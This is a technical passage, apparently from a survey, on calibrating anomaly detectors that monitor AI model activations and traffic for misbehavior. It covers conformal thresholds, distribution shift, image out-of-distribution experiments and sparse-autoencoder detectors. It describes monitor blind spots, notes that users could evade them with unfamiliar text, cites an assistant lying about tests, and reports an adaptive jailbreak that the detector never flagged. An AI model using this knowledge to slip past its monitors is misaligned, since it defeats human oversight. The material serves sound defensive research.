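1. Engineers set aside n benign cases as a calibration set, train the detector without them, and freeze it.
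2. They score every case in the calibration set.
3. For each new case x with score s(x), they compute a p-value:

   p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

4. They flag x if p(x) is at most α, the tolerated false alarm rate.

In the first section's table, the ten reference chats score from 4 to 48. A new chat that scores 40 has a p-value of 2/11, or 18%, so at α = 10% the detector lets it pass. One that scores 49 has a p-value of 1/11, or 9%, and triggers an alarm. The table's threshold of 40 was therefore slightly too low to guarantee a 10% false-alarm rate on new chats.

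The guarantee depends on exchangeability. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain informally in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that a sequence is exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. If a new benign case is exchangeable with the n calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it ranks among the top k with probability k/(n + 1), barring ties. This holds however bad the detector is, so the guarantee covers false alarms but not recall.

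With n benign calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false alarm rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 cases. With exactly 999, the detector flags only cases that score above all of them, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

Even 999 calibration cases guarantee the target rate only on average over possible calibration sets, and a company has just one. Bates and colleagues note that the actual rate for a given set follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where n is the number of cases, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. For 999 cases and α = 0.1%, this is Beta(1, 999), so the company has a 37% chance that its actual rate is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%.

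A company that wants more certainty needs more data. Gao's formula for the number of calibration cases is n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), where α is the target false-positive rate and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. The highest calibration score is a safe threshold only if at least one calibration case falls in the most suspicious fraction α of benign traffic. All n cases miss that region with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so this probability must be at most δ. For 95% confidence, a 5% rate requires 59 independent cases and a 0.1% rate requires 2,995.

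A guard model that scores in round numbers may also have no useful threshold near the desired false-alarm rate. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked two language models for the probability that an email was phishing. Claude Sonnet 4 used only 11 different values, and a threshold chosen on separate validation data to give 1% false alarms gave 4%. Conformal calibration kept the rate at 0.8% but reduced recall from 94% to 88%. GPT-4o used ten values, and conformal calibration cut its recall from 89% to 56%.

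Conformal calibration limits the share of benign cases that the detector flags, but reviewers may care more about the share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected value of the share of false alarms. It sorts the p-values of m cases, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m, and flags those k cases. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, show that a small calibration set can make the procedure useless. With 1,000 calibration cases, 1,000 new cases and α = 10%, it flags either no cases or at least ten. If the batch contains only five anomalies, even a perfect detector finds 3% of them on average. By the same arithmetic, reliably finding 100 cases of misbehavior in a million exchanges at α = 10% requires about 100,000 benign calibration cases, even with a perfect detector.

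### When new traffic does not match the calibration set

Under benign shift, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Bista and colleagues tested this by calibrating on legitimate emails from one source and testing on legitimate emails from another. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, a fine-tuned BERT classifier, a small language model, flagged 2.1% of 801 SpamAssassin emails when calibrated on Enron's corporate email, and 1.1% when calibrated on SpamAssassin emails. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1% both from Enron to SpamAssassin and from SpamAssassin to Enron, so a change of source does not always push the false-positive rate above the target.

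Gao found a larger discrepancy on AgentDojo, where the calibration and test cases involved different user tasks. An activation probe's threshold was certified with 95% confidence to flag at most 10% of benign cases, but it flagged 14 of 75 (18.7%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

Bista and colleagues bound the false alarm rate on new benign traffic at α + ε, where α is the target rate and ε is the total variation distance between the old and new benign traffic. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. If 5% of new traffic belongs to kinds with no counterpart in the calibration set and the rest is unchanged, ε is 5%, and a 1% target can become a false alarm rate of nearly 6%. If all of the traffic belongs to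 such kinds, ε is 100% and the bound rules out no false alarm rate.

### A separate threshold for each group

The obvious remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. The company scores benign chats against other chats and benign code against other code. Exchangeability then has to hold only within each group, so each group's false alarm rate stays controlled even if the mix of chats and code changes. *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) proves a general version for non-overlapping groups, where each group's threshold depends only on its own calibration data.

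We can estimate what this gains by assuming that each benign group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, centered to match the group's false alarm rate in the opening table. We also assume that misbehavior scores follow the same bell curve in every group, again of that width and centered to give 90% recall at the original threshold, and that misbehavior makes up the same share of each group's traffic.

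| Threshold | False alarms: chat | Code | Unfamiliar text | Overall | Recall on unfamiliar text | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set on chat | 1% | 3% | 50% | 3.95% | 90% | 90% |
| One threshold, set for 1% overall | 0.06% | 0.26% | 18% | 1% | 64% | 64% |
| One threshold per group | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 15% | 84% |

At the same overall false alarm rate, separate thresholds catch 84% of misbehavior, compared with 64% for a single threshold. But they miss most of the misbehavior in unfamiliar text, so a user could evade the monitor by writing that way. They would miss less if unfamiliar features raised the scores of misbehavior as much as those of benign text.

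Each group needs its own full set of benign cases. A 0.1% false alarm rate requires at least 999 cases per group, so 100 groups need 99,900. Collecting them at random takes even longer, because the company would have to sample about a million conversations to find enough from a group that makes up 0.1% of benign traffic. Gao had too little data on a second agent benchmark, where 23 independent benign cases were not enough to certify even a 10% false alarm rate with 95% confidence. The monitor raised no alarms, and Gao did not count its zero false alarm rate as a success.

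Small groups also get less precise thresholds. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) shows this for prediction sets, which are ranges of answers meant to contain the true one 90% of the time. The finite-sample correction is 1/(n_g + 1), where n_g is the group's size, so it is 3 percentage points for the smallest group (32 people) and 0.3 points for the largest (355 people).

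For a group that the company has never sampled, n_g is 0 and every p-value is 1, so the detector can guarantee its false-alarm rate only by never raising an alarm. The company would probably use a threshold from another group, without any guarantee about false alarms, or send such conversations to human reviewers. It also has to identify the group correctly. If its software mistakes a legal contract for chat, it will apply the chat threshold to the contract.

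Making the groups smaller does not solve this. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) points out that a guarantee for every individual input is impossible without assumptions about the distribution. Developers therefore have to choose groups in advance, for example by topic or language, or by clustering activations as some one-class detectors do.

### Reweighting and shift alarms

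If the mix of traffic changes but the kinds stay the same, engineers can reweight the old calibration cases instead of collecting new ones. Each case gets a weight w, its probability in the new traffic divided by its probability in the old. *ConfHit* (2026) gives the resulting p-value, which becomes the following when high scores are suspicious:

p(x) = (w(x) + total weight of calibration cases with scores ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + total weight of all calibration cases)

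Suppose the calibration set has 900 chats and 100 pieces of code, and code has since grown from 10% to 50% of traffic. Each piece of code gets a weight of 5 and each chat about 0.56. If three chats and two pieces of code score higher than a new piece of code, its p-value rises from 0.6% to 1.7%, and a detector with α = 1% no longer flags it. The smallest possible p-value for code also rises, from 0.1% to 0.5%, so the company would need more data to keep a strict threshold.

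Reweighting cannot help with kinds of traffic that are missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples of them to weight. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) states that the method requires such examples and that what counts as normal must stay the same for any given input. It also warns that a few heavily weighted cases can make the calibration unstable.

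Engineers usually have to estimate the weights, often by training a classifier to tell old traffic from new. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on the internal representations of four safety classifiers. For three of them, old and new traffic were perfectly separable, so every calibration case received the same minimum weight. The reweighting therefore had no effect, and nothing signaled the failure. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions helped with shift over time, but Leong did not remeasure the other types of shift.

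A monitor can also watch for a change in traffic and recalibrate when one comes. A conformal martingale detects changes by treating the p-values as a series of bets. In one version described by Hennhöfer and colleagues, the monitor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by ½/√p for each new p-value. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the stake unchanged and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise it from 1 to 125. If traffic has not changed and the p-values meet the method's conditions, the chance of the stake ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. *WATCH* (2025) combines martingales with weighted p-values, so a monitor can adapt to some changes and still raise an alarm about others.

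Shift alarms also need representative reference data. Leong's version compares the distribution of recent scores with a fixed reference sample, and its false alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on heterogeneous traffic until he recalibrated it on representative data. A shift alarm also doesn't show whether the new traffic is harmless. Someone has to review a sample before adding it to the calibration set, because otherwise a wave of misbehavior would raise the threshold and go undetected.

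### Estimating the share of unseen kinds

A company can still estimate how much of its traffic belongs to kinds it has never sampled. The method dates from the work of Alan Turing and I. J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), and biologists use it to estimate the chance of finding new genetic variants. The Good–Turing estimate is

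share of traffic from unseen kinds ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (sample size)

*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the quantity on the left equals the chance that the next conversation drawn is of an unseen kind. The formula estimates this chance as the fraction of conversations in the sample that are the only one of their kind. This makes sense if the sample could have arrived in any order, because a conversation that arrived last would have been new only if no other conversation in the sample was of its kind.

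Suppose reviewers sort 1,000 randomly chosen benign conversations by kind, and 30 kinds appear exactly once. The estimated share of benign conversations that belong to unseen kinds is then 30/1,000, or 3%. Even if the company calibrates the detector to a 0.1% false alarm rate on every known kind, the overall rate could be as high as 0.97 × 0.1% + 3%, or about 3.1%. In a million benign conversations, the known kinds would cause about 970 false alarms. Conversations of unseen kinds would cause 15,000 if the detector flagged half of them.

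The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/n, where n is the number of conversations. The typical error is therefore up to 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 conversations and up to 0.8 points with 10,000. When the unseen share is very small, the relative error may stay large, and *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator avoids this for every distribution.

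The answer also depends on what reviewers count as a kind. Few kinds will appear only once if they file every program under "code", but many will if they separate programs by language and purpose. A useful division groups traffic that gets similar scores from the detector, but reviewers can check this only for kinds they have already seen. The sample must also come from the traffic the monitor will run on. If the company had applied the formula to its English chat logs before the launch, it could have found almost no unseen kinds and learned nothing about the code and contracts that came later.

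## Image experiments with more kinds of normal data

With labeled images, researchers can directly vary how many kinds of data count as normal. They treat some classes as normal and others as anomalies, then repeat the test with more normal classes. Most of these experiments date from 2020 to 2024 and used networks that are small by today's standards, but they isolate the effect of variety better than records of deployed systems do.

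### From 50 classes to 1,000

Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, trained classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each subset contained between 50 and 1,000 randomly chosen classes, with 700 pictures per class. Such a classifier gives every class a probability, and a common method treats a picture as novel if the largest of these probabilities is low. The novel test pictures showed plants, scenery and textures that belonged to none of the 1,000 classes.

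Huang and Li report FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, with normal pictures counted as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of normal pictures, then measure the share of novel pictures it also accepts. For a monitor, this is the share of anomalies missed at a 5% false alarm rate. The missed share rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000, so recall of anomalies fell from about 83% to 23%, even though each classifier had its own threshold.

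Part of this loss probably comes from the score. A classifier choosing among dozens of similar dog breeds often splits its probability among several of them, so even a clear photograph of a dog can look doubtful. To address this, Huang and Li sort the classes into eight groups, such as animals and plants, and add the answer "others" to each group. A picture counts as novel if the classifier assigns it to "others" in every group. On the plant photographs, the old score's miss rate rose from 21% to 63% as classes were added, while the grouped score's miss rate rose by less than five percentage points. Even random groups beat the old score on three of the four test sets, which suggests that the "others" answer helps whether or not the groups are meaningful.

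A wider comparison did not find this advantage. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested about 40 methods under the same conditions and reported separate results for novel pictures that are hard to detect and those that are easy. With 1,000 classes, the grouped score had an AUROC of 0.73 on the hard pictures and 0.83 on the easy ones, compared with 0.76 and 0.85 for the largest-probability score.

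In their results, the largest-probability score got worse on both sets of novel pictures when the number of classes rose from 200 to 1,000. ASH, a method that discards most of a late layer's activations before scoring, was an exception on the easy pictures, where it improved from 0.94 to 0.96, but it fell from 0.82 to 0.78 on the hard ones. The network for 1,000 classes was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

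The Mahalanobis distance did especially badly. Zhang and colleagues measured the distance to the nearest class center and got an AUROC of 0.55 on the hard pictures with 1,000 classes, barely better than guessing. Huang and Li got 0.46 on the plant photographs. So knowing where every normal cluster lies was not enough, as Morteza and Li's simulations would suggest. A variant that subtracts the distance to the overall center of the data reached 0.77 in Zhang and colleagues' test, so much of the problem lay in how the detector used the distances.

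### From one normal class to five

Lee and Lee (2020), in *Sub-clusters of Normal Data for Anomaly Detection*, kept the anomalies fixed while they added normal classes. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They started with airplanes as the normal class, then added cars, birds, cats and deer, in that order. The anomalies were dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

The experiments compared two kinds of detector. A self-supervised detector learns from a task that needs no labels, such as predicting the angle of a rotated picture. The other kind is an ordinary classifier that learns to tell the normal classes apart, so it needs at least two of them. Its score is the largest probability it assigns to any class.

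| Normal classes | AUROC, self-supervised detector | AUROC, classifier of normal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | – |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

With five normal classes, the self-supervised detector performed close to chance, while the classifier did as well as it had with two. Lee and Lee argue that the features that separate cats from deer also help separate both from dogs. Training does not push a detector to learn those features if it treats all normal pictures as one class.

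The last three classes added to the normal data were all animals, as were three of the five anomaly classes, so the normal data became more similar to the anomalies as well as more varied. The decline therefore does not measure the effect of the number of classes alone. Lee and Lee added the classes in only one order. Adding ships and trucks to the normal set, with other vehicles as anomalies, might have produced a different curve.

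They ran a more controlled test on ImageNet, changing only the labels and keeping the pictures the same. Ten kinds of car were normal, and other vehicles, such as golf carts, were anomalies. A classifier that learned to separate the cars into two groups had an AUROC of 0.58, and one that learned to distinguish all ten kinds had 0.71. Finer labels are not always better, though. When Lee and Lee divided mammals into four clusters at different levels of the ImageNet hierarchy, the AUROC peaked at 0.79 on the second level and was 0.75 on the fourth.

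Singh, Luo and Li (2021), in *Multi-Class Anomaly Detection*, found a similar decline on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. They tested DeepSVDD, a neural version of the sphere method that packs normal inputs tightly around a center. Its mean AUROC was 0.85 with two normal classes, 0.73 with five and 0.65 with nine. But the number of anomaly classes fell from eight to one as the number of normal classes rose, so the experiment cannot show how much of the decline came from the added normal classes.

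Singh and colleagues also asked whether it would be better to train a separate detector for each normal class and accept any image that at least one of them accepts. They argue this would be worse, because every added detector is another chance for an anomaly to get through. If nine independent detectors each accept 10% of anomalies, together they accept 61%. A company with separate detectors for chat, code and translation would have the same problem if it let through every conversation that any one of them accepted.

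However, their proof that pooling is better assumes that the pooled detector's output equals the average of the separate detectors' outputs. A single Gaussian fitted around two clusters breaks this assumption because it rates the empty space between them as most normal. The results for DeepSVDD on CIFAR-10 were also mixed. With nine normal classes, the pooled version's AUROC ranged from 0.31 to 0.68 depending on the anomaly, and the separate version's ranged from 0.36 to 0.59. Training one detector per class with the other normal classes as negative examples helped more. On Fashion-MNIST with nine normal classes, this reached a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.65 for DeepSVDD.

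### When nobody has labeled the kinds

Classifying the normal data requires labels, which a stream of real conversations doesn't have. Park, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Wrong with One-Class Anomaly Detection?*, studied normal data that contains several classes without the detector knowing which example belongs to which. Their method has four steps:

1. A network learns to compress and rebuild the normal pictures, which gives each picture a short list of features.
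2. A clustering algorithm divides the pictures by these features.
3. A classifier learns to predict the cluster of each picture.
4. The detector flags pictures for which the classifier is not confident of any cluster.

In one test the normal data was a group of handwritten digits that mix curves and straight lines, such as 2 and 6. The new method reached an AUROC of 0.93, compared with 0.70 for DeepSVDD, the best of the one-class methods. But on traffic signs it came first for only three of the six groups. For warning signs it scored 0.65, while DeepSVDD scored 0.73.

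The clusters have to match distinctions that matter for the anomalies, which is harder in natural pictures. Lee and Lee also tried their approach without labels, comparing each test picture with its nearest normal neighbors in a feature space learned from unlabeled data. The average AUROC was 0.66, only slightly above the self-supervised detector's 0.62. The method did best where the learned features matched the true classes well. On pictures of the cat family, it scored 0.66, below the self-supervised detector's 0.76.

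### One inspection model for every product

Factories use anomaly detection to find damaged goods. A standard test set, MVTec, has 15 categories of objects and textures. A detector trains on undamaged examples, then has to find scratches, dents and similar flaws. Developers used to train one model for each product, but a factory with many products would prefer one model for all of them.

The switch hurts the performance of most methods. The table gives AUROCs on MVTec from Bin-Bin Gao (2025), who proposed the OneNIP method in *Learning to Detect Multi-class Anomalies with Just One Normal Image Prompt*.

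| Method | Models | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | One per product | 0.996 |
| SimpleNet | One for all products | 0.782 |
| PatchCore | One for all products | 0.898 |
| UniAD | One for all products | 0.965 |
| OneNIP | One for all products | 0.979 |

UniAD and OneNIP are reconstruction models, which take in the features of a picture and are trained to reproduce them. Because the training pictures show only undamaged products, developers expect the model to reconstruct a scratched screw as an intact one, so that the difference between input and output reveals the scratch. This method fails if the network learns to copy its input, because it then reproduces the scratch too. Researchers call this copying the identity shortcut.

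A model is more likely to learn the shortcut of copying its input when the normal data is varied. A model trained only on screws can learn what a screw looks like, but a model trained on 15 products has to rebuild many different shapes and surfaces, and copying works for all of them. *Feature Purified Transformer With Cross-level Feature Guiding Decoder* (Lin, Chen and Chen, 2024) attributes this to the wider region that the normal data occupies inside the network, which is the same effect as stretching a single Gaussian over several clusters.

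UniAD discourages copying by rebuilding each patch of a picture without using that patch or its neighbors, only the rest of the picture. This works less well for flaws that blend into their surroundings. OneNIP also gives the network one picture of an undamaged example of the same product for comparison. During training, the network learns to restore artificially damaged pictures to their original state and to locate the damage more precisely.

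These methods close most but not all of the gap on MVTec. OneNIP ranks a damaged product below an undamaged one in 2.1% of pairs, about five times as often as SimpleNet does with a separate model for each product. Adding more variety lowers OneNIP's AUROC only slightly. When Gao combined MVTec with two other collections, for a total of 30 categories, OneNIP's average AUROC was 0.945. Three separate OneNIP models, one for each collection, would average 0.952 over the same categories.

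All 30 categories appeared in training, however. OneNIP keeps a normal picture of each known product and uses the most similar one as the reference for each test picture. When Gao gave it a picture of a metal nut as the reference for screws, its AUROC on screws fell from 0.914 to 0.673. A new product has no suitable reference picture, so the model would have to use the wrong one. The method therefore handles variety its developers have already collected, but not benign shift.

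Lin and colleagues add that the usual ways to prevent copying are inadequate when the anomaly is a whole unfamiliar class rather than a small flaw. Their model predicts the picture's class, then suppresses the features that least match a stored prototype of that class. They report that it beat earlier methods by an average of 9% in this setting. The approach also relies on a list of known classes, and a wrong prediction would lead it to use the wrong prototype.

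### When only the style is new

The anomalies so far have been new objects or damage. A sketch of a dog also differs from a photograph of a dog, but most users would still want a classifier to recognize the dog. Researchers call a change in the kind of object a semantic shift, and a change only in its appearance a covariate or non-semantic shift. For a misbehavior monitor trained on English conversations, harmless French conversations are closer to a covariate shift.

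Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, measured the two shifts separately. They trained a classifier on photographs of 173 kinds of object, then tested it on photographs of other kinds and on sketches and quick drawings of the original 173 kinds. They counted all three as inputs to detect. In the table, both sets of drawings count as harmless instead, and each detector's threshold is set to flag 5% of ordinary photographs.

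| Test pictures | Largest-probability score | Hsu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of new objects | 15% | 14% |
| Sketches of familiar objects | 20% | 38% |
| Quick drawings of familiar objects | 21% | 83% |

Both detectors flagged familiar objects in a new style more often than new objects in a familiar style. The newer method outperformed the old score only at detecting new styles, and was slightly worse at detecting new objects. Flagging new styles improves results on a benchmark that counts every unfamiliar picture as an anomaly, but in a monitor it would cause many more false alarms without improving recall.

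Researchers have since moved toward treating restyled pictures as normal. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced tests in which a detector must accept familiar classes in new styles and still flag new classes. One test simulates a system that learns to recognize COVID-19 from chest X-rays from a single source. Chest X-rays from other hospitals count as normal, while bone X-rays count as anomalies. In another test, the training data are handwritten digits, and the restyled normal data include photographs of house numbers. An established detector accepted nearly everything in that test, including pictures of clothing and scenery. Detectors can therefore miss anomalies, as well as raise false alarms, when normal data include unfamiliar styles.

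Yang and colleagues propose a score that tries to remove style:

score(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here p(x) is the estimated density of features from the top of the network, which reflect both content and style. The second density, p(xₙ), is estimated from simple statistics of the first layer, which mostly reflect style. If content and style are independent, the subtraction leaves only content. The score clearly beat earlier ones in the paper's experiments. But assuming independence would be risky for an assistant's traffic, because some misbehavior occurs mainly in one kind of conversation. For example, false reports about tests come up in coding sessions, so a score that removes everything typical of code could also remove some of the evidence of misbehavior.

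Zhang and colleagues extended the full-spectrum test to ImageNet, using blurred and otherwise corrupted pictures, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs, and concluded that it significantly challenges every current approach. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that all the detectors it examined react to covariate shift. It also describes a compromise called failure detection, which counts a restyled picture as normal only if the classifier labels it correctly. A monitor has no equivalent test because nobody knows in advance which conversations it will judge correctly.

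The size of the change in style matters too. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) graded pictures of new classes on eight levels each of difference in content and style. The AUROC of most detectors rose by nearly 0.4 from the lowest to the highest level of content difference. Greater differences in style had a much smaller effect, usually making new objects slightly harder to detect. The researchers then generated pictures in more extreme styles, such as paper cutouts. Many detectors flagged more of these pictures as the style became stranger, apparently because they treated the style itself as new. This may explain why Hsu and colleagues saw such a strong reaction to quick drawings.

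### Special methods and better classifiers

Domain generalization researchers have proposed many training methods meant to reduce errors caused by style by making a network ignore it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared a range of them with plain training, which pools all the data and minimizes the average error. The paper introduced a benchmark called DomainBed, which has seven datasets. In one of them, a network trains on three of four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and has to classify pictures in the fourth. When all the methods were tuned with equal care, no specialized algorithm beat plain training by more than one percentage point on average.

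Koh, Sagawa and colleagues reached a compatible result in *WILDS* (2021), a benchmark of real shifts such as new hospitals and new camera locations. Accuracy fell on the new sources, and existing methods for handling such shifts did not remove the gap. Both benchmarks measure classification, not detection, but Zhang and colleagues also found no reliable winner among detectors. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ASH was the best of their methods that work on an already trained network. On the hard pictures for CIFAR-10, it scored 0.75, compared with 0.88 for the simple largest-probability score.

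In *Open-Set Recognition: A Good Closed-Set Classifier Is All You Need?* (2022), Vaze, Han and colleagues found that an ordinary classifier's accuracy on known classes correlated strongly with its ability to detect pictures from unknown ones. This held across many networks. When they improved a plain classifier with standard techniques, such as longer training and stronger data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures), it matched or beat specialized methods on several benchmarks.

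Zhang and colleagues' results partly support this. They tried six kinds of augmentation on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Five raised both the classifier's accuracy and the AUROC of the largest-probability score on the hard novel pictures, while the sixth lowered both. The gains were modest, at most 0.015. The pattern was weaker with 200 classes. The augmentation that gave the highest accuracy also gave the largest-probability score its highest AUROC, but it reduced the AUROC of ASH from 0.82 to 0.79.

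Huang and Li found that larger pretrained networks improved both classification and detection. But when they retrained more layers of the same network on the 1,000 classes, accuracy rose while detection sometimes got worse. They suspect that the network adapted too closely to the known labels and became overconfident about everything else. So accuracy is a useful guide to detection, but developers still have to measure detection itself. Variety also still matters, because a better classifier can improve detection at every level of variety and detection can still fall as variety increases.

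### From classes of pictures to kinds of behavior

The experiments are most informative about how a detector represents its reference data. A method that draws one loose boundary around airplanes, cats and deer is likely to make the same mistake with activations from chat, code and fiction, if these also form separate groups. The benefit of learning to distinguish kinds of normal data may carry over for the same reason. The exact scores won't carry over, because they depend on which classes the researchers chose and how similar the anomalies were to the normal data.

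In most of these tests, a frog is an anomaly only because the researchers left frogs out of the normal set, so a detector that flags every new class is always right. A misbehavior detector that flagged every new kind of conversation would raise many false alarms, because most of them are harmless. New kinds of conversation are more like the restyled pictures, but those still show only familiar objects, whereas a first request to translate a contract may change the style, subject and task all at once.

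Misbehavior also occurs within familiar kinds of activity. A coding session in which the assistant lies about its tests is still a coding session, so in this respect it is more like a scratched screw than an unfamiliar animal. The industrial results are therefore the closest match to misbehavior detection. However, undamaged screws look so alike that one picture can show what a normal screw looks like, while honest coding sessions vary too much for one session to represent them all.

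Researchers can also count the classes in an image dataset, and each image normally has one label. Conversations don't divide naturally into a fixed number of kinds, so researchers can't tell from an experiment that goes from 50 to 1,000 classes where an assistant's traffic would fall on that scale.

A user trying to evade a monitor would adapt to it, but the pictures in these experiments are fixed. The 5% false alarm rate common in image research is also far too high for monitoring heavy traffic, so recall at that rate is a poor predictor of recall at a usable threshold.

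## Detectors trained only on safe activations

Most of the image experiments started from clean class labels, which developers monitoring a language model usually lack. Chen and colleagues argue that a one-class detector can work on a language model's activations, even though they have thousands of dimensions, because activations from any one kind of text occupy only a small part of that space. They tested this on six models and also measured how new kinds of benign text affect the detector.

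### Sparse autoencoders and local sparsity

A language model seems to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents concepts as nearly perpendicular directions. A space has room for far more of these than of exactly perpendicular ones. Each number in an activation then reflects many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to pull the concepts apart. Its encoder turns an activation a into a longer list of features z, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

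z = max(0, W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂z + b₂

Training picks the weights W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ that minimize

‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_d)

The first term of the autoencoder's training loss penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active feature, so most features are exactly zero. Chen and colleagues trained one autoencoder per model, using only safe text, and gave each 16,384 features. In Llama 3 8B, an average response activates 66 of them.

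Local sparsity is a stronger property: only a small fraction of the 16,384 features are active anywhere in a neighborhood of similar inputs. This holds if similar inputs share their features. For example, two recipes might activate nearly the same 66 features, while a recipe and a proof share few. A detector that compares each response only with its neighbors then has much less to estimate.

Chen and colleagues checked this by grouping safe responses into clusters and counting how many directions account for 90% of the variation within each cluster. The typical count was between about 18 and 41, depending on the model. In 20 dimensions, the minimum number of balls for the ball-drawing algorithm described earlier drops to about a million. That figure may be too low, since the remaining 10% of the variation may matter too.

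The same measurement on all safe responses, without clustering, gave 43, 72 and 78 directions in three of the models. So the data vary along fairly few directions even as a whole, and along fewer within each cluster.

### How FreqMask-KM works

The simpler of the two detectors that Chen and colleagues propose is FreqMask-KM. It has five steps:

1. **Encode.** Run each safe response through the model, take the activation at the last token, and convert it to autoencoder features.
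2. **Cluster.** Divide the safe responses into 50 to 200 clusters with K-means, which alternates between assigning each example to the nearest center and moving each center to the mean of its examples.
3. **Mask.** Count how often each feature is active across all safe responses, keep the most frequent ones (between 25 and 400, depending on the model) and ignore the rest.
4. **Score.** Encode a new response, find the nearest center μ, and add up the differences over the kept features: s(x) = Σ |zⱼ − μⱼ|.
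5. **Decide.** Raise an alarm if s(x) is above the threshold.

Suppose the autoencoder has only four features and the mask keeps the first three. The chat cluster is centered at (4, 1, 0, 0) and the code cluster at (0, 1, 6, 0). A new response has the features (3, 5, 0, 7). It is 8.1 from the chat center and 10.5 from the code center, so the detector assigns it to chat. Over the kept features, it differs from the chat center by 1, 4 and 0, which add up to a score of 5. The mask drops the fourth feature because safe text rarely activates it, so that feature adds nothing to the score, however strong it is.

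A feature active mainly when the model lies would be rare in safe data, so the mask would probably remove it. The detector therefore has to rely on common features being unusually strong or weak. Chen and colleagues found this pattern. Among the kept features, safe and unsafe responses in the same cluster typically activate almost the same set, with a median overlap of at least 94% in every model.

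The other detector, LearnedMask-LoRA, learns a separate mask for each cluster and, for most models, small adjustments to the autoencoder. Its score is the adjusted autoencoder's error in reconstructing the activation. It takes about an hour to train, compared with ten minutes for FreqMask-KM.

### Results on familiar benign text

The six models range from 1.5 billion to 26 billion parameters. For each one, Chen and colleagues collected about 206,000 safe examples, using 80% to fit the detectors and 20% to test them. The examples include math problems, programming tasks, exam questions and general instructions.

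The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples per model come from three benchmarks. BeaverTails covers requests for harmful content, ToxiGen covers hateful language, and HarmBench supplies attacks that use eight methods to get around a model's safeguards. The safe set also includes the benign parts of BeaverTails and ToxiGen, and the model's own refusals of HarmBench attacks. The detectors' reference data therefore included harmless text on the same subjects as the unsafe text, and the benign test examples came from the same pool.

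The table averages the results over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall at a 5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised linear probe | 0.99 | 94% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.91 | 62% |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.90 | 47% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.90 | 61% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.89 | 48% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.86 | 44% |
| DeepSVDD | 0.49 | 6% |

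The Gaussian mixture models benign data as several bell-shaped clusters and flags responses that it assigns low density. DeepSVDD, the neural sphere method from the image experiments, did no better than guessing. On the smallest model, no one-class detector reached an AUROC of 0.80.

Chen and colleagues put the gap to the supervised probe at 0.04 to 0.08 in AUROC and regard it as the tradeoff for not having to know the unsafe distribution in advance. The gap looks larger at a fixed 5% false alarm rate, where the probe misses 6% of unsafe responses and the better local method misses 38%. However, the comparison favors the probe because it was trained on labeled examples of the same three categories. The experiment doesn't test the probe on a kind of harm missing from its training labels, which is the case that motivates one-class detection.

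The unsafe examples were also fixed in advance. When Chen and colleagues ran an adaptive attack, which keeps revising a prompt until the model complies, it succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B and 47 of 50 to the smallest model. FreqMask-KM flagged none of them. The attack was designed only to overcome the model's refusals, not to lower the anomaly score, so an attacker who knew about the detector would do at least as well. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only to detect attacks that don't adapt.

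### Whether the detector has to be local

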